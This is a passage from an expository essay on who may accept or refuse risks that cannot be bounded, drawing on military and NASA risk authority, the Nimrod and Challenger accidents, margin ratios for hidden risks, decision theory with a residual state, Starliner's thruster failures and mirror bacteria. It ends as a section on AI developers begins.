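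Each part of the agency must also decide how often to review the assumptions behind its acceptances. NASA doesn't prescribe the interval, and an acceptance does not automatically lapse when its review is due, so the review requirement is weaker than an interim acceptance.

### Military and computer-security systems

The US military grades hazards under the standard MIL-STD-882. The current edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is MIL-STD-882E with a first set of changes. DeLuca (2024) reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in it and was planning for a successor.

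The standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability to give a risk level, and the level determines who can accept the risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names the officials, and the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) provides numbers for aircraft. Together they give these limits for a catastrophic accident, which includes any accident that kills someone:

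| Probability per flying hour or sortie | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Below one in a million | Medium | The programme's manager |
| From one in a million to just below one in 100,000 | Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, above the manager |
| One in 100,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition executive |

These limits apply to a single hour or flight, so they are less strict than they look. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year with a risk of one in 100,000 per hour would average one such accident a year. The Air Force therefore also requires an estimate of the losses over the whole period for which the risk is accepted.

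For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must agree before anyone accepts the risk. Forbes (2015) explains that the users, unlike the acquisition officials, will be exposed to the danger, so they should be able to block an acceptance. Their agreement doesn't oblige the official to accept. A 2012 presentation hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, recommends that the representative be about as senior as the risk acceptor, presumably because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse.

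An acceptance covers only the equipment and conditions that the official considered. If later accidents or user feedback show that the risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone has to accept the revised risk (AcqNotes, *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*).

Britain changed its system after an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the Ministry of Defence had paid outside companies to produce a safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was safe, and that it missed obvious dangers. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he called the result "paper safety" and complained of obscure language, too little input from the people who flew the aircraft, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. He had wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted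 80 of his 84 recommendations, but not this one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

The new system makes three levels of commander, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)*, a delivery duty holder owns low risks, an operating duty holder owns medium and high ones, and a senior duty holder owns very high ones. New duty holders must review every existing risk rather than rely on a predecessor's acceptance of it. For each one, they must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

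The operating duty holder also issues a personal statement that the risks are tolerable. Flying stops if that statement is missing or withdrawn (Atherton, 2014). The default is therefore to stop flying unless one identifiable person shows that it is safe.

Under the British grid, the wide range of estimates for the facility's risk would not affect who decides whether to accept it. A one in ten yearly chance of catastrophe means a 65% chance over ten years, which the grid treats as a high risk. A one in a million chance is a medium risk, and the operating duty holder owns both. But the duty holders have a separate rule for risks that could cause widespread harm or a political reaction. The senior duty holder must own such a risk and tell the Secretary of State before accepting it. This rule is useful when the estimate is very wide because it depends on the kind of harm and can be applied without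 estimating the probability.

For computer systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a similar role, the "authorizing official". Its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) lets this senior official delegate most of the work to a representative, but not the decision to accept the risk. The official can refuse to authorise a system, or authorise it with conditions and either a fixed end date or continuous monitoring. NASA uses authorizing officials for its own computer systems, and a project manager must coordinate with them when a risk affects both a system and a project.

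### Which figure decides who decides

Suppose the facility's manager may accept a yearly probability of catastrophe of up to one in 100,000, a director may accept up to one in 1,000, and only the board may accept more. Who decides then depends on which figure the organisation takes from the range.

| Figure used | Yearly probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | One in a million | Manager |
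| Geometric midpoint (the middle of the logarithmic scale) | 0.0003 | Director |
| Mean, with weight even on the logarithmic scale | 0.0087 | Board |
| High end | One in ten | Board |

Using the low end of the estimate keeps the decision with people who know the plant, and it spares the board from reading about every poorly studied hazard. But it gives managers more authority the less they know about the risk. A manager who wanted to keep a decision could keep asking specialists until one gave a low enough figure.

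The geometric midpoint is less sensitive to one worried specialist and suits limits set at powers of ten, but it gives the low end of the range as much influence as the high end. If an optimist extended the bottom of the range from one in a million to one in a billion, the midpoint would fall to one in 100,000. The decision would then move from the director to the manager, even though the worst case would be as likely as before.

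The mean is the natural choice if the limits are meant to control expected losses, but calculating it requires weighting the possible losses by probability, and the manager may supply those weights. A small change in the weight on the largest losses can determine whether the director or the board decides, so the manager should not be able to choose the weights alone.

Using the high end of the range requires no weights and ensures that whoever signs has authority over the worst outcome they might be accepting. But it sends the board many risks that are probably small, and it gives analysts who want to avoid the board a reason to report narrower ranges than they believe. Someone who wanted to stop a project could also raise the high end with a far-fetched scenario.

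NASA's rules suggest a compromise in which each limit has a confidence level attached. In an example about a new launch vehicle, managers require 90% confidence that its reliability is above 99%, so they would tolerate up to a 10% chance that it is lower. For the facility, the organisation might let the director accept the risk only with at least 90% confidence that it was below one in 1,000. If the probability is spread evenly across the range of estimates on a logarithmic scale, the confidence is only 60%, so the board would decide.

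The required confidence matters as much as the limit. At 50% confidence, this rule would give the same result as the geometric midpoint and send the decision to the director. In one variant of NASA's example, managers accept 50% confidence in the vehicle's reliability in return for environmentally friendly propulsion. That may be a sensible trade for an uncrewed rocket, but a manager who makes it should have to say so.

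Past forecasts are another reason not to rely on a central estimate. The US Air Force's *Risk Identification and Acceptance for Airworthiness Determinations* (2011), which later guidance has replaced, told staff to expect established aircraft to be lost at about ten times the predicted rate. Part of the gap comes from causes that designers can't control. If the facility's estimates were low by the same factor, a risk estimated at one in 200,000 would be one in 20,000, and the manager would have no authority to accept it.

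For a potential catastrophe, it seems best to decide who may accept the risk by using the highest probability that the evidence can't rule out, and to let the board hand the decision back if that probability turns out to be far-fetched. Closing the facility needlessly for a month while the board reviews the case does far less harm than would be expected from running it for that month at the mean probability of catastrophe.

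The limits also need to apply over a fixed period. Otherwise a manager could avoid referring a yearly risk of one in 10,000 to the director, who should decide on it, by accepting it one month at a time.

### What escalation adds and what it loses

A more senior person often has more options. The facility's board, for example, could move the plant or give up the contract that created the deadline. NASA notes that a higher level may be able to reduce a risk that a lower level had to accept. Escalation also records that senior people knew about the danger.

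Escalation can also reduce conflicts of interest, since a manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to favour the low end of the range. But more senior people can have larger conflicts. Suppose the company that owns the facility has assets worth 10 units and would go bankrupt if it had to pay more. A catastrophe would cost the public 1,000 units but the company only 10, so the company's break-even probability is one in ten. Its board could run the facility at any probability in the range without expecting to lose money. It would be better to send the decision to a regulator or an insurer that doesn't share the company's interest. Similar conflicts arise at AI companies when the people who approve a new model are also responsible for its commercial success.

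Escalation takes time, especially when several levels must agree. Air Force programmes used to go through several formal risk acceptances by senior acquisition officials while they tested a new aircraft. A temporary memorandum in the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) replaced these with a single acceptance of the design's risks before the first flight. For major programmes, the senior official would then review high risks at least once a year, and staff had to report any new high risk immediately. The department expected the change to cut its airworthiness office's workload by 20%. But the main acceptance comes before anyone has flown the aircraft, when people know least about it, so the later reviews are very important.

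Technical detail can also be lost as a decision moves up to a higher authority. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice. If each of three levels has a 90% chance of passing on a crucial doubt, the doubt reaches the top only 73% of the time. Sending the specialists' own words with the summary, or letting the specialists speak to the board, avoids most of this loss.

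Adding people can also weaken responsibility. Haddon-Cave, speaking at the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference, listed "complexity" and "dilution" as two of the main themes of the Nimrod story. A manager may sign expecting the director to check, while the director signs assuming the manager already has. Unclear ownership of risk was also a problem on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Britain's duty holders partly address this problem by recording each transfer of risk. A senior duty holder who takes over a risk must record the change and tell the junior one what they decided. Only one person owns the risk, though someone else can manage it from day to day.

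Escalation therefore works best when the higher authority can do something the first person could not. In the example, the director's limit equals the break-even probability, so the board sees only risks whose expected loss, on the figure used, exceeds the benefit. Unless the board can reduce the risk, investigate it or identify a benefit the calculation left out, it has no better grounds for accepting the risk than the manager had.

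### Imposing a risk on other people

Someone with the authority to accept a risk for an organisation may still have no right to expose people outside it to that risk. In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson distinguish the people who bear a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide whether to take it. An amateur climber fills all three roles. At the facility, the owner decides and benefits, while the neighbours bear most of the risk.

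The break-even calculation leaves out this difference because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe is known to be one in 2,000. The expected loss is half a unit a year and the benefit is 1 unit, so running the facility passes the test. But if the owner keeps the whole benefit, the neighbours lose an average of half a unit a year and get nothing.

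One response is to give everyone a right not to be put at risk without their consent. In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff say this leads to paralysis, because almost everything people do, including driving to work, puts someone else at some risk. Even if each of 1,000 neighbours independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to the facility, the chance that all of them would agree is about one in 23,000. The usual alternative, approving whatever has greater total benefits than costs, allows an owner to endanger a few people for the sake of many. Hayenhjelm and Wolff examine several theories that try to avoid both problems and find difficulties with all of them.

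Letting a representative accept a risk on people's behalf, as NASA does, avoids paralysis but doesn't always amount to consent. Astronauts volunteer, train for years and can leave the programme, but none of this is true of people under a rocket's flight path. The official who consents for them runs the agency that wants to launch. An elected council or an independent regulator would have a better claim to speak for the facility's neighbours. Whoever speaks for them needs to know the whole range of the estimate and where it came from, because someone who has heard only the geometric midpoint has not consented to a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

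The owner could also offer to compensate the neighbours. If the probability were known to be one in 2,000, the owner could pay them slightly more than half a unit a year and still make a profit. With the facility's actual range, a fair payment could be anything from a thousandth of a unit a year to 100 units, and the owner earns only 1. Neighbours who judged by the mean would want 8.7 units. The negotiation would fail, which would show that the owner can profit only if the neighbours accept a lower estimate than their own. Money also can't compensate people whom the catastrophe kills, and a promise to pay survivors is worth little if the catastrophe would bankrupt the company.

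Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but argues that exposing someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people gain from living in a society that allows driving. The facility's neighbours could have a similar reason to accept it if it supplied their electricity, or if other towns took on comparable risks for their benefit.

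This criterion rules out justifying the neighbours' losses by someone else's profit. It gives less guidance on how to measure a person's advantage when nobody knows the probability. Catastrophes are a particular problem because a fair system depends on risks and benefits evening out over time, and people who die in the first disaster never receive their share of the later benefits. The larger the possible loss, the stronger the case for asking the neighbours' representatives before running the facility, and for letting them refuse.

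### When any one of several people can go ahead

Sometimes several organisations can each take the same risk on everyone's behalf. Suppose five laboratories independently work out how to make a virus more contagious, and each has to decide whether publishing the method is safe. Publication would in fact be a disaster. If each laboratory has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

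Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can happen even when no one is selfish or reckless, because the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the act, much as an auction tends to go to the bidder who most overestimates the prize. The same problem arises when any one person can block a project. If five people can each block a safe project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 67% chance that someone blocks it.

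The table applies this to a single facility controlled by five people. As in the earlier inspection example, the facility has an 8.7% chance of a design flaw that would make it lose about 99 units a year. Each person judges correctly 80% of the time. The last column is the average yearly cost of both kinds of mistake.

| Who must judge it safe before it runs | Chance of running it if flawed | Chance of stopping it if sound | Average cost of mistakes |
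|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% | 5.8 units |
| One person, named in advance | 20% | 20% | 1.9 units |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 6% | 0.55 units |
| At least four of the five | 0.7% | 26% | 0.30 units |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 0.62 units |

Stopping the facility without asking anyone would lose 0.91 units, because the facility is probably sound. Relying on one person's judgement is therefore worse here than stopping without asking, and a rule that lets any of the five go ahead is much worse. This supports making the risk acceptor get agreement from others first, as NASA does, but doesn't count against naming a single acceptor. The results depend on the five making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same consultant's report, agreement from all five may be no better than agreement from one.

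Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't communicate, each can allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence than they would need alone. Each of the five laboratories would have to cut its own chance of error from 20% to 4.4% to bring the chance that any of them publishes back to 20%. The third remedy is for each person to defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote or the ruling of an official body, even if it seems mistaken to them.

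The other controllers' restraint is evidence of a flaw. Suppose one of the facility's five controllers thinks the facility is sound but learns that the other four have examined it and think it is flawed. If all five are equally reliable, the chance of a flaw rises from 8.7% to 86%. A controller who ignored this would be giving their own opinion more weight than four equally reliable ones.

This reasoning can go too far. The others may have held back because they had not looked, feared criticism or had nothing to gain, in which case their inaction is weak evidence of danger. One person may also have evidence that the rest lack and can't safely share it. A strong habit of conformity would discourage whistle-blowers, including Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The remedies also work best among people who want the same result. Competing companies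 may understand the curse and still go ahead because each expects a rival to do so first. A regulator can remove that pressure by requiring its permission, but only if it has authority over all of them.

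## Refusing a risk that nobody can bound

A board or regulator may have full authority to accept a risk and still be unable to find out how large it is. Whoever accepts a risk has to state how much of it remains. Suppose the facility's board signs a form that puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at "one in a million, or possibly much more". The form sets no upper limit, so the board has agreed to whatever the risk turns out to be. Supporters of refusal argue that nobody can accept a risk on those terms, and that signing the form amounts to ignoring it.

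A wide range can still be bounded. If tests and records show that the facility's yearly probability of catastrophe cannot exceed one in ten, the board knows the worst it would be accepting. It can refuse the risk as too high, and the owner then needs to make the facility safer. But if the range stops at one in ten only because the most worried specialist named that figure, nobody can say why the probability couldn't be one in five. The owner then needs evidence before anyone can tell how much safer the facility has to be.

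### The objection that every choice has unknown risks

Refusing one risk means taking others. If the facility closes, its customers may turn to an older plant that nobody has studied. Changes made for good reasons can also increase risk. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Space Shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then struck the spacecraft, which raised the chance of losing the crew by about 80%, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett).

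Critics of refusal can add that no activity has a certain upper limit on its harm, because nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete. Someone who refused every partly unknown risk would have to refuse both to run the facility and to close it.

This objection shows that an unknown risk is not in itself a reason to reject an option, but options can still differ in how much unknown risk they carry. A plant with 50 years of records probably has fewer surprises left than a new design. To compare the two, the owner needs some way to estimate the unknown risk in each.

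### Using past surprises to set a margin

Benjamin and colleagues examined how far calculated risks had fallen short of actual ones. Engineers usually use a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of losing a spacecraft or melting a reactor core. They list the ways an accident could happen and add up their probabilities. The total leaves out accidents that nobody thought of, and it is also too low if people greatly underestimated the likelihood of a known danger.

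The Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger and Columbia. After the second accident, analysts built a detailed model of the Shuttle's risks and used it to estimate in hindsight how dangerous each flight had been. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at about one in 12. In 1982, a consultancy relying on engineering judgement had estimated the Shuttle's risk at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

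Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what engineers had learned from the two accidents, leaving the risk that a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. The actual risk was about five times that figure before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th. Engineers already knew of the hazards that caused the accidents. The rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and foam could damage the spacecraft, but earlier successes had made the engineers overconfident.

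Other rockets also failed more often when they were new. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen had flown at least five times, and 28% of their first five launches failed (21 of 75). The failure rate over all launches of all 19 systems was about 7%. Part of the improvement came from better technology, but improvement of this kind usually comes mostly from finding and fixing unexpected faults.

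Nuclear core melts have also exceeded their predicted rate by a similar ratio. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years of operation. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is four times the predicted rate, and the assessment had not covered the causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

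From these records, Benjamin and colleagues suggest how much to add to a calculated risk before a new system first operates. They express the addition as a multiple of the calculated risk, which they call the margin ratio. The system passes if

calculated risk × (1 + margin ratio) ≤ highest tolerable risk

The last column of the table applies this to the facility, using the break-even probability of one in a thousand as the highest tolerable risk.

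| Margin ratio | Typical conditions | Main evidence | Highest calculated risk allowed at the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Several rockets after 125 flights | One in 1,000 |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta rocket | One in 2,000 |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | Shuttle, if later improvements had been in place | One in 3,000 |
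| About 4 | The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety and management is hierarchical | Shuttle as it was | One in 5,000 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets | One in 10,000 |

The owner should stop running the facility if an assessment puts its risk at one in 2,000 and the margin ratio is 4, because the total risk is then one in 400 and the expected loss is 2.5 units a year. The assessed risk alone would seem to justify running it.

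### Where the margin stops working

The method assumes that unlisted risks rise and fall with the calculated ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that many repairs protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

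A narrow repair doesn't have this effect. Suppose the facility's calculated risk is one in 2,000 and its unlisted risks really are four times as large. Engineers then fit a second valve that halves the calculated risk and does nothing else. The formula now gives a total of one in 800, but the true figure is about one in 440, because the unlisted risks haven't changed. An owner could keep adding valves until the facility passed the test while leaving most of the danger in place.

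The ratios are also rough. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of analysing the same rockets give quite different starting failure rates. The Shuttle ratios leave out any hidden risks that the two accidents didn't reveal.

A bigger problem is that most of the data come from machines that failed in several per cent of their flights. A multiplier of five or ten may be about right for those machines but far too small for a calculated risk of one in a million. A 1% chance of error can make the overall probability a thousand times the calculated one, as in the earlier example of a flawed safety report. Benjamin and colleagues restrict the method to full assessments whose results agree with the records of similar systems. The facility's specialists, who disagree by a factor of 100,000, don't have such an assessment.

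The early failures also made the rockets safer. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the chance of failure typically halved over about the first 40 flights, because engineers corrected each fault after it appeared. People can't improve a facility this way if its first failure is the catastrophe.

### Giving weight to "none of the above"

If no similar systems exist, the owner can still reason about dangers that nobody has listed. Standard decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and treats anything off the list as impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026) relax this assumption in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They let each listed state have a weight between 0 and 1, which shows how seriously the decision-maker takes it as a possibility. They also add a "residual state", with its own weight, for everything missing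 from the list.

The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The owner can therefore give the unlisted dangers more weight without reducing the weight of any listed one.

Dominitz and Manski give the example of Cogley and Sargent's 2005 study of American monetary policy, which covers a period beginning in 1960 and treats the central bank as averaging over three models of the economy. Economists had not yet developed two of those models in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think those two belonged in the residual state, since nobody in 1960 could have named them.

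Nobody knows how well each option would turn out in the residual state. Dominitz and Manski ask only for limits on the *difference* between the options. Suppose running the facility beats stopping by *D* on the listed dangers. If something unlisted happens, stopping would turn out better than running by at least *a* and at most *b*. With a weight of *m* on the residual state, the decision-maker who adds up weighted values should

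- run if *D* ≥ *mb*
- stop if *D* ≤ *ma*.

Between those two conditions the rule gives no ranking. Their version of minimax regret always gives an answer. It multiplies each possible regret by the weight of its state and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

Suppose engineers have shown that the facility's listed dangers have a combined yearly probability of one in 2,000, and the owner gives that finding full weight. Running the facility is then half a unit better than stopping it. The specialists also agree that an unlisted danger would make running between 10 and 1,000 units worse than stopping.

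| Weight on the residual state | Adding up weighted values | Weighted minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below one in 2,000 | Run | Run |
| Between one in 2,000 and one in 20 | No ranking | Stop |
| Above one in 20 | Stop | Stop |

Dominitz and Manski use this to work out when a precautionary principle follows from ordinary decision rules. For it to follow, one option must be well understood, and surprises must be likely to make the other worse. The possible damage from those surprises, multiplied by the weight, must also exceed the known advantage of the riskier option.

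This answers much of the objection that every choice has unknown risks. Suppose the facility powers a region's hospitals, so that an unlisted problem could make either choice up to 1,000 units worse than the other. The lower limit *a* is now −1,000, and adding up weighted values never favors stopping, however much weight the owner gives the unknown. Once that weight passes one in 2,000, the regret rule produces a tie, so the case for precaution depends on one option having worse surprises than the other.

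Dominitz and Manski do not extend maxmin, the rule of judging each option by its worst case, to the residual state. If every outcome has a positive value, giving an impossible state a weight of zero reduces its value to zero, which makes it look like the worst case. An event that everyone has ruled out could then determine the choice.

Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision-maker may struggle to choose the weight, and they plan to study whether people find the idea useful in practice. Past surprises can sometimes guide the choice. If unlisted risks at similar plants have been four times as large as a calculated risk of one in 2,000, they add about 2 units of expected loss, well above the half-unit advantage of running the facility. The owner also has to defend the upper limit on the damage. If nobody can set that limit, the regret rule requires stopping the facility at any weight above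 zero.

### Starliner's thrusters

In 2024, NASA had to decide whether to refuse a risk it could not bound, with two astronauts already in orbit. They had flown there in Starliner, a Boeing capsule built to carry crews to the International Space Station. Thrusters had failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might get hotter than their design allowed. NASA accepted the risk for a crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, according to *We failed them*, The Space Review's account of the investigation NASA published in February 2026.

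Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station the next day, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew flew it by hand while controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and then it docked. The investigators later approved of the decision to continue, because backing away might have made the problem worse.

NASA had expected the capsule to stay for as little as eight days. It extended the visit by days, then by weeks, while engineers tested thrusters on the ground. SpaceNews reported that the tests reproduced the fault. A Teflon seal had swelled in the heat and restricted the flow of propellant. But engineers couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home. Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said officials didn't know how much the crew could use them before running into trouble.

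The risk of bringing the crew home on Starliner had no defensible upper limit. NASA (2024) announced on 24 August that the spacecraft would return empty because the "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet the agency's requirements for human spaceflight. Officials described the decision as very close, although everyone representing NASA at the final review agreed with it. Boeing had been willing to bring the crew home on Starliner.

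Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September. Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, but that is weak evidence about whether NASA was right, because even a capsule with a one in 20 chance of killing its crew lands safely 95% of the time.

The return flight revealed another fault. A thruster failed in the crew module, the part that comes back through the atmosphere, whereas the August debate had been about thrusters in the service module. The investigators found that losing one more thruster, the only remaining backup for that direction of movement, would have killed anyone on board. Refusing to fly the crew protected them from this danger, even though the decision was made for a different reason. Repairing only the known fault would have left them exposed to it.

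### Who had to prove what

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up in 1968 to advise NASA, watched the decision closely. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA because the agency "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe", and contrasted this with assuming safety and making the people who disagreed prove otherwise.

The investigators heard a different account in their 66 interviews with staff, from line engineers to senior managers. Some thought that NASA was having to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said that arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described shouting in meetings.

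Both accounts may be accurate. Engineers may have felt they had to prove danger during weeks of working meetings before senior officials demanded proof of safety at the end of August. An organisation's rules can require proof of safety while its meetings require proof of danger, and the panel's members, who attended formal reviews, were better placed to see the rules being followed. The interviews took place after the event and record what some people felt rather than how often it happened, but they still show that a written rule is not enough to ensure that meetings follow it.

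It was also unclear who owned the risk. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had already noticed confusion between a Boeing-run meeting that assessed the data and a NASA board that then asked for more analysis. The panel could not tell how anyone had decided to waive a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module, apparently without the data to justify it. The thruster that failed on the way home was in that module.

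In its next annual report, the panel criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap or close call during the flight. According to SpaceQ, the panel found that this had left staff at NASA and Boeing unsure who had authority over decisions and who owned the risk. The panel recommended that NASA's rules require a prompt declaration whenever something threatens a crew or spacecraft. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

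### The value of a second spacecraft

NASA could tolerate the consequences of refusing because it had another way to bring the astronauts home. SpaceX's Dragon capsule had been carrying crews to the station since 2020. The station had room for two extra people, and Wilmore and Williams had already completed the parts of the test that needed a crew. NASA removed two astronauts from the next Dragon flight to free seats for Wilmore and Williams, who stayed until March 2025. The longer stay was a large disruption but far better than an accident.

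If Starliner had been the only spacecraft available, refusing to use it would have left the crew on the station, which has its own dangers, until engineers understood the thrusters or somebody built an alternative. The same evidence about the thrusters might then have justified flying the crew home in Starliner. The strength of the case for refusal therefore depends partly on what people decided years earlier about backups.

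The investigators named three root causes: NASA had supervised the programme too loosely to understand the capsule, Boeing had integrated its systems poorly, and managers had accepted more risk because they wanted a backup, with two companies able to carry crews. The schedule added pressure, because in 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme had a launch date less than six months away. According to the table of margin ratios, such a programme should have assumed it had large hidden risks.

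NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in February 2026 that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. In June, NASA and Boeing were still working out what the next uncrewed flight needed to show (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026). They later scheduled that cargo flight for January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026), but NASA did not know when it would certify the capsule for crews (Wall, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*, 2026).

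### Mirror bacteria

Some scientists want to refuse the risk of creating mirror bacteria before anyone is able to make them. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and genetic molecules.

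In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror organisms, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They warned that immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to attack them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists concluded that nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

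The warning relies on inference, because no mirror bacteria exist yet. They might grow poorly, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists found no convincing reason why mirror bacteria could not survive outside a laboratory.

Refusing gives up little for now. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. The most promising use of this research is in drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and chemists can make those without a living mirror cell. People would give up more if they also refused the earlier steps. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, could make useful molecules more cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Scientists discussed where this research should stop at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

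One laboratory's refusal protects nobody if another goes ahead. The most optimistic laboratory therefore determines the outcome with mirror bacteria, as it does with the five laboratories deciding whether to publish a dangerous method.

### When refusal is reasonable

The comparison with the alternative can be put into numbers. Let *h* be the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that the evidence cannot rule out if the facility runs, and *k* the highest it cannot rule out if the facility closes. Both include unlisted dangers. At worst, running is worth 1 − 1,000*h* and closing is worth −1,000*k*. Closing has the better worst case if

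*h* − *k* > 1/1,000

For the facility, *h* is at least one in ten. If closing it is harmless, *k* is zero and the owner should refuse to run it. If closing it could cause an equally bad disaster at the hospitals, and nobody can put that probability below one in ten either, the difference between *h* and *k* may be zero and the owner no longer has a case for refusing. The owner should then look for another option, such as giving the hospitals their own generators, which would lower *k* and make closure acceptable.

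The formula compares the worst outcome of each option, so it shares maxmin's weakness of ignoring all the other outcomes. As with precautionary principles, people who want to refuse a risk should also be able to describe how the harm could happen. The swollen seal in Starliner's thrusters meets that requirement, and so does the way immune systems recognise bacteria.

The losses from refusal also add up over time. The facility loses up to 1 unit a year, so five years of refusal can lose it as much, on average, as a one in 200 chance of catastrophe. Refusing is still better than accepting a risk that might be one in ten every year, but five years of refusal would be a poor choice if a month of tests could have settled the question and nobody ran them.

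### What it takes to lift a refusal

A refusal lasts until someone has bounded the risk, so whoever refuses should say what would count as a bound. They need to name the limit, the period it covers, the confidence they require and who will judge the evidence. The scientists' demand for "compelling evidence" about mirror bacteria leaves most of this open, which is understandable for an organism that doesn't exist. Isaacman's conditions for Starliner are more specific, but people can still disagree about whether engineers have fully understood a cause.

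The refusal must also leave some way to gather the evidence while it is in force. A closed facility can't accumulate accident-free years, but its owner could test parts of the plant, fill the tanks with a harmless substance or study similar plants elsewhere. NASA can fly Starliner without a crew. Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. If nobody can describe a safe way to meet the conditions, the refusal amounts to a permanent ban, and its supporters should argue for it as one.

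Correcting the fault that prompted a refusal should not be enough to lift the refusal. Starliner's second thruster failure and the corrosion at Davis-Besse were both outside the problem officials were debating. The conditions for lifting a refusal should include a search for other faults by people who did not build the original model, and a margin for any faults they miss.

The owner could state that the facility will stay closed until independent engineers are 90% confident that the yearly probability of catastrophe is below one in a thousand. The engineers would assume that unlisted dangers add four times the calculated risk, so the calculated risk would have to be below one in 5,000. They would report on their progress every six months. If a report is late, an interim acceptance should lapse, but a refusal should stay in force, because otherwise a missed deadline would allow the facility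 to restart.

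## How AI developers decide on risks they cannot bound

Companies that build advanced AI also take risks that nobody can bound, and most have chosen to go ahead with safeguards. Some of their leaders think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, and experts' estimates of its probability vary widely.

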